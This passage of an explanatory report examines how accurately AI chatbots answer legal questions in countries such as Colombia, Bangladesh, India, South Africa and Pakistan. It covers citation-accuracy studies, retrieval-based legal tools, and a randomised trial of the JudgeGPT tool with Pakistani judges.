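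Models also import foreign law, sometimes even when the user names the country. In Thaldar's fire story, Grok referred to a "delict of negligence", which mixes South African law with the English and American law of torts. When the law firm Allens tested models on Australian law, British and European law influenced many of the answers, although the firm had asked for an Australian perspective.

Models also misapply real local law. In the garage case, DeepSeek cited *Nortje v Pool* to support a broad right to repayment, but the court in that case had rejected such a general claim. Because the case is real, a user who looks it up may trust the answer more.

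### Fifteen models on Colombian law

The largest recent test suggests that models now misapply the law much more often than they invent it. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 1,042 questions to 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have since overtaken all three. The researchers told each model to answer as an expert in Colombian law but gave it no legal texts or internet access.

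Gemini did best on the multiple-choice questions, with 90.5% right. Written answers were much weaker. A legal expert and two law students reviewed a sample from all 15 models and considered 42% of the sampled answers useful to a practising lawyer. Whether an answer sounded relevant was almost unrelated to whether it was correct, which is a serious problem for someone who can't check it.

The models cited numbered laws or rulings 5,140 times in the answers that Manrique and colleagues examined most closely. About 53% of the citations were correct, 45% were to real law that didn't support the claim, and under 2% were to law that doesn't exist. The researchers don't report how many of the incorrect citations were to foreign law.

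Citation accuracy depends heavily on the model. GPT-5.4 got 90% of its citations right, while the weakest model got only 23% right. Even at 90% accuracy, a complaint that cites five laws has about a 40% chance of containing at least one wrong citation, if errors are independent.

Asking a second chatbot is a poor way to check the first one's answer. When several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 84%, which was lower than Gemini's score on its own.

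Four of the ten hardest written questions asked for article numbers in Colombia's 2022 law on conciliation, a way of settling disputes without a trial. These questions test memory more than understanding, but someone who can't afford a lawsuit may need that law more than most other laws.

The study has no comparison country, so its results can't show that models perform better on American law. Few other tests could provide that comparison. Manrique and colleagues cite a review of 41 legal tests published since 2018. Only six covered Latin America, and all six were about Brazil.

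### Real questions from Bangladesh

Colombian law students and lawyers wrote the questions in that test. For *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context*, Aftahee, Farhad and colleagues (2025) instead collected 250 questions that Bangladeshis had posted in a Facebook group where lawyers reply. They asked four models, all now old, to answer in Bengali as a Bangladeshi legal expert, in five sentences or fewer.

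Many of the models' answers were well organised, but some included invented cases, wrong procedures or advice that could harm the user. Three Bangladeshi lawyers rated OpenAI's model significantly higher than the others, but an AI grader's scores showed no such difference. In Colombia, an AI grader ranked the models much as the experts did. Researchers therefore need to check an AI grader against local lawyers in each country before relying on it.

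The instructions named the country but also steered the models towards its criminal law by describing an expert in "Bangladeshi Penal Codes". Family law was the most common subject, and only 42 of the questions concerned crime. Bangladesh combines law inherited from Britain, acts of its own parliament, Islamic law for personal matters and the customs of indigenous communities. One woman's husband had divorced her by triple talaq, an Islamic form of divorce, and she wanted to know her rights to their joint property. Knowing the country isn't enough to determine which body of law applies to each part of her question.

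The lawyers on Facebook also wrote informal replies that concentrated on what to do next, while the models wrote more structured explanations. Someone facing eviction may find the name of the right office more useful than a structured explanation of tenancy law.

### Supplying the law itself

The obvious remedy is to give the model the statutes and judgments, but someone has to put them online first. Laws.Africa's *Knowledge Bases for trustworthy African legal AI* lists collections for countries including Ghana, Namibia, South Africa, Tanzania and Uganda that developers can connect to a model. Many are still in preview. Such collections can also help courts. mySociety's *The state of African Legal Information Institutes* found that free legal databases improved the quality of domestic case law, which had been underdeveloped before digitisation.

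Retrieval should make a model less likely to invent sources, since it can cite documents it has been given, but it does less to prevent the model from misapplying the law. Manrique and colleagues cite research in which commercial American legal tools with retrieval still gave wrong answers 17 to 33% of the time. No published test seems to compare the same model with and without the relevant statutes in a low- or middle-income country, so the size of the benefit there is unknown.

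*Grahak-Nyay* (2025) presents a consumer-rights chatbot for India that retrieves passages from an up-to-date collection of consumer law. Its developers also built a set of 300 annotated conversations. Legal experts judged the chatbot effective, but ratings of conversations don't measure whether anyone got a refund.

### Jugalbandi in India

Jugalbandi is a better-known Indian chatbot. Rathi and Banerjee, in *Ecosystem Development for Digital Public Goods*, describe it as a platform for legal information and government services built by OpenNyAI, a group started by the Indian organisation Agami. Its founders hoped that clearer legal information in local languages would help reduce India's backlog of court cases.

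According to the ABA Journal, a user sends the service a text or voice message over WhatsApp. One model turns speech into text, and another translates the text into English. The service uses OpenAI's technology to help produce an answer, translates the answer back into the user's language, and sends it as both text and audio. The language models come from AI4Bharat, a government-backed research lab.

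Transcription, translation into English, answering and translation back can each lose important details. If each step preserves them 95% of the time (an invented figure), only about 81% of answers keep them through all four steps. A mistake about whether someone owns, rents or merely occupies a field could lead the model to apply the wrong area of law, even if it knows Indian law perfectly.

Voice messages help people who can't read, but users still need a phone that runs WhatsApp. About 40% of India's 1.2 billion mobile subscribers had no smartphone in 2021. OpenNyAI has since released software for building similar chatbots on other channels, including websites.

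No published evaluation seems to measure how often Jugalbandi's legal answers are right, or whether its users went on to receive a benefit or settle a dispute. The same seems to be true of Maya, a South African chatbot that gives legal advice, including on how to report gender-based violence, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *South Africa AI Justice Atlas*.

### Advice to consult a lawyer

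Bangladesh has about 40,000 registered lawyers for more than 165 million people, or one for roughly every 4,100. Price and distance are bigger obstacles to getting legal help than this national ratio. If one person in a hundred needed a lawyer in a given year, each lawyer would have about 41 new clients, which is manageable. But Aftahee and colleagues report that even basic advice often costs several thousand taka (a few tens of dollars), and that rural areas often have no legal services at all.

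The value of advice to see a lawyer, like that of a referral to a doctor, depends on the chance of reaching good help, the cost of trying and what is at stake. A lawyer's fee may be worth paying to keep a family's land but not to recover a week's wages. The chatbot could first suggest the Facebook group, a legal aid office or a mediator, and reserve referrals to a lawyer for cases with a court deadline or a risk of prison. Good figures on how many people can get free legal aid would make this advice easier to judge, but the studies of AI rarely include them.

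People sometimes manage with AI and no lawyer. Thaldar describes a South African case, *Makunga v Barlequins Beleggings*, in which the High Court praised the quality of a self-represented litigant's AI-generated arguments. Having a lawyer doesn't guarantee accuracy. In *Parker v Forsyth*, a Johannesburg court reprimanded lawyers for submitting cases that an AI tool had made up.

### Pakistan's JudgeGPT trial

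Judges are better able than the public to catch a wrong citation, but they have less time. Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) describes a trial with 1,559 of Pakistan's trial judges, about half the total.

Their tool, JudgeGPT, runs on OpenAI's old GPT-4 family and searches 128,292 judicial opinions and 943 Pakistani statutes. It passes the ten best-matching passages to the model, which is instructed to cite only the cases it receives. Judges can open each source to check it. The researchers randomly assigned 1,197 judges to get the tool with training in its use, 180 to get it with a general course on law and technology, and 182 to get only the general course.

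Access to the tool alone achieved little. Judges with the specific training sent about 212 more prompts than those without the tool, while judges with the general course sent only 25 more. Training also led judges to use the tool more for summarising and improving text, and less for open-ended legal questions, where the model is more likely to fabricate information.

Courts with more trained judges resolved more cases, and appeals didn't rise. In the median district, where about 20% of judges had the tool and the training, the estimated increase in resolved cases was 1,848 a year, or 6.3%.

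The increase looks surprisingly large. If it all came from the trained fifth of judges, those judges must have resolved nearly a third more cases. Yet they logged in only once or twice a week and sent roughly one prompt for every five cases a typical judge decides. The researchers randomised judges rather than districts, and had only one year of court records after the first training course. Their checks support a real increase, but later data are needed to confirm its size.

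Speed also does not show whether the decisions were good. An AI grader compared earlier and later opinions by the same judge. It rated the later opinion better in 59% of comparisons for judges with the tool and training, and in 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers, taken together, agreed with the grader about 71% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other. Higher courts may take years to review the cases. In about a fifth of prompts, judges asked the tool to do substantial parts of their work, such as assessing the right decision. In *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), John Zeleznikow, a professor of law and technology, accepts that the courts became faster but doubts that the trial shows better justice.

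### Rules for judges

Pakistan's courts had already tried AI without a special tool. Daily Pakistan reported that a judge asked ChatGPT whether a 13-year-old could get bail under Pakistani law. Naming the country was enough for ChatGPT to find the relevant statute, the Juvenile Justice System Act 2018. But it cited section 12, and the Act's rules on bail are in section 6.

In April 2025, the Supreme Court of Pakistan recommended national guidelines under which judges could use AI only as an aid (Malik, 2025, *SC seeks AI use to enhance efficiency*). According to Nukta, the court told judges to "trust but verify" and cited a 58% rate of false legal output from GPT-4. *Large Legal Fictions* reports the same figure for questions about American cases, so even the court's warning seems to have relied on American evidence.

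About a third of the 3,152 court employees in an official survey in Colombia had used AI. In 2024, the country's Constitutional Court ruled on the use of AI. When Manrique and colleagues asked 15 models which judge had written the ruling, the models did very badly. South Africa has no specific regulation of AI in court proceedings, but its judges have held lawyers responsible for checking what they submit. Comparable evidence on how such rules affect judges' work in Kenya or Nigeria is hard to find.

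### From the right country to the right law

The legal evidence more clearly supports a default to American law in English than a general default to the law of rich countries. British users get the wrong law too, and Chinese speakers tend to get China's. Rich and poor users may differ in how easily they can notice and correct the mistake, but none of these studies measured that.

Nobody has properly tested whether accuracy is lower for poorer countries or for those whose law is harder to find online. *Place Matters* (2025) found that rates of invented law differed significantly even among Los Angeles, London and Sydney, so income can't explain all the variation. A useful test would ask a current model equivalent questions in English about the law in Britain, Ghana and Malawi, and have lawyers in each country grade the answers.

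Giving a model context helps it choose the right country, but the South African and Colombian tests show that it can still get a lot wrong after that. Giving it the statutes is more promising but less well tested. To help the woman asking about her joint property, the model would also need to find out which law governs her marriage and which nearby office would take her case.
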